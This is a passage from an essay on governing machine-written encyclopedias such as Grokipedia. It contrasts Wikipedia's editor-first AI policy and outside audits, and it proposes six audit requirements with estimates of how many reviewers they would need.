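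The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy, announced in April 2025, uses AI for routine work and leaves judgment to editors. Albon and Zia's *Our new AI strategy puts Wikipedia's humans first* lists its priorities as automating moderators' tedious tasks, making information easier to find so that editors have more time to deliberate, helping with translation, and mentoring newcomers. According to Data Phoenix's *The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy focuses on supporting rather than replacing editors*, the foundation rejected two alternatives. It decided against using AI only incidentally, partly because easily produced AI text would overload editors, and against investing mainly in AI-written content, because models make errors and volunteers might become discouraged.

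The strategy doesn't rule out machine-written articles for good. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate and onboard newcomers*, its reasoning is that producing them before improving moderation would overwhelm editors, though the balance may shift. English Wikipedia's editors went further when they adopted their ban in March 2026. In June, Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that invented facts had become less common with newer models but were still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

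### Outside auditors

Outside researchers have done most of the publicly known checking of Grokipedia. They are independent because they choose what to measure, but they see only what the operator publishes and can't change the text. DiResta and Robertson identified the site's months-long freeze from public logs and archived copies. Updates resumed about seven weeks after they published, but nothing shows that their report was the reason.

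| Arrangement | Who decides | What the people see | What the people can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic encyclopedia's workshops | Management, advised by editors | A sample of the model's answers | The rules for all later answers, if management agrees |
| Wikipedia editors using a model | The editor, then anyone who objects | The model's text, its sources and the article's history | Any sentence |
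| Reader requests on Grokipedia | Grok | The article and its log of requests | A passage, if Grok agrees |
| Outside auditors | The operator | Public pages and logs | Nothing directly |

None of these arrangements would be enough for a machine-written encyclopedia. Wikipedia's editors have the most power but supply most of the labour, while the workshops need very little labour but let the owner make the final decisions. A workable procedure would have people set the rules, check samples and decide appeals, and let outsiders verify that this happens.

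### A minimum procedure

The following six requirements are a proposal, and the numbers in them are starting points that an operator could adjust.

1. **Published source rules that anyone can contest.** The choice of sources can turn a majority view into a minority one, so readers need to know how the operator chose them. The rules should also cover age, since the Nordic editors found outdated articles in their own collection. To test compliance, an outsider draws 100 citations at random, applies the published rules and counts how often the pipeline broke them. The outsider also challenges one grade with good evidence and checks that a reasoned reply appears in public.

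2. **A citation check by a system other than the author.** A model that checks its own work may repeat its own mistakes. Ross told the panel that linking a particular claim to a particular source is where AI usually fails. A tester can plant 200 unsupported sentences among supported ones, without telling the operator which they are. The checker should catch at least 90% of them and reject no more than 5% of the supported sentences. People should also read some of the claims that passed.

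3. **A neutrality audit by several judges.** LLM judges differ so much in strictness that a single one can make the same articles look mostly neutral or mostly biased. Every quarter, several models from different companies should rate the contested and random samples, alongside human readers from opposing political camps. The operator publishes the articles, the prompts and each judge's ratings. Another team should be able to rerun the audit and get similar results.

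4. **A permanent edit log.** Grokipedia's log relabelled old approvals as rejections. Each entry should record the old text, the new text, the reason and the model version, and later changes should add entries without altering earlier ones. The operator can publish a daily fingerprint of the log, a short code computed from all its entries that changes if anybody alters one. An outsider downloads the log twice, six months apart, and checks that every old entry is still there unchanged.

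5. **Appeal to a person, with a deadline.** The person deciding must be able to change the article, and the operator must show the passage that supports a disputed claim. Otherwise somebody in Charlie Savage's position has to prove that an event never happened. A reasonable deadline might be three days for claims about living people and 30 days for the rest. Auditors can test this with real errors from their samples. They report the errors in different wordings and count how many the operator corrects on time and whether the wording affects the verdict.

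6. **Public notice when updating stops.** Readers of a frozen encyclopedia may take old information for current. Each article should show when the pipeline last checked it, and a notice should appear across the site within two days of any halt in reviewing requests. Outsiders can submit one plain, well-sourced correction a week and record when the replies stop.

The procedure needs more than a few people but far fewer than 1,500. Quarterly audits of 1,000 articles, with two readers spending 30 minutes on each article, take about 4,000 hours a year, or two full-time reviewers. If each contested article takes a reader four hours instead, the audits need nine full-time reviewers.

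Appeals are harder to predict, but Grokipedia's logs allow an estimate. On the popular pages that DiResta and Robertson sampled, people made roughly 95,000 requests in a little over nine months. If Grok rejected 30% of them and everyone it rejected appealed, reviewers would have about 28,500 appeals to read. At half an hour each, that would take about 14,000 hours, or nine to ten full-time reviewers over the period. If only 5% of the requests led to an appeal, one or two reviewers would be enough. The whole procedure would take between four and 19 reviewers, though a system that people trusted might attract more appeals.

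### Would the reviewers be independent, willing and competent?

Critics could object that paid reviewers answer to the owner. In the Nordic case, even respected senior editors could not stop management from setting their rules aside. *Encyclopædia Britannica* also pays its editors, yet its political articles scored slightly less biased than Wikipedia's in Greenstein and Zhu's comparison. Britannica's business depends on its reputation for reliability, while an owner who wants an encyclopedia to promote a political view has different incentives, and salaried staff are unlikely to resist for long.

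The operator could give a fixed sum to an outside body, such as a university, which would hire the reviewers for set terms and publish their decisions. The owner could still end the funding or ignore the decisions, but it would have to do so publicly. The tests above limit how far the owner can mislead people, because none of them depends on trusting the reviewers.

Volunteers don't have to be paid, but they may not come. On Grokipedia, a few very active accounts sent a large share of the human requests. People may not want to donate work to a company's product, especially if a model can overrule them. Community Notes is also limited by volunteers' time.

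Teaching may be a better source of reviewers. Wiki Education is introducing an exercise in which participants take an article containing text that its AI detector flagged, read the cited source and try to verify the claim. The exercise suits a machine-written encyclopedia because anyone who can open and read the source can do it. Classes could check thousands of citations, though they would stop during holidays and couldn't handle urgent appeals. The programme also shows that a small staff can change what contributors do. After it began giving guidance and intervening in autumn 2025, the share of student text that the detector flagged fell from its peak that spring to just above 10%. However, some students may simply have learned to disguise machine text.

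Panels of randomly chosen citizens would be independent of both the owner and the most active volunteers, but they would lack expertise. Narayanan's study of summaries suggests that untrained raters don't reliably agree with experts, and the newcomers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed struggled to tell good text from bad.

The operator can divide the work by what each group knows. Panel members from opposing camps can judge whether an article describes their own side fairly, even without a degree. Specialists should judge how much space a minority theory deserves, and they should see the source pool and its scores as well as the finished article. Because many specialists on contested subjects have publicly taken a side, the operator should choose them from more than one camp, publish their names and affiliations, and print beside the article any disagreements they can't settle.
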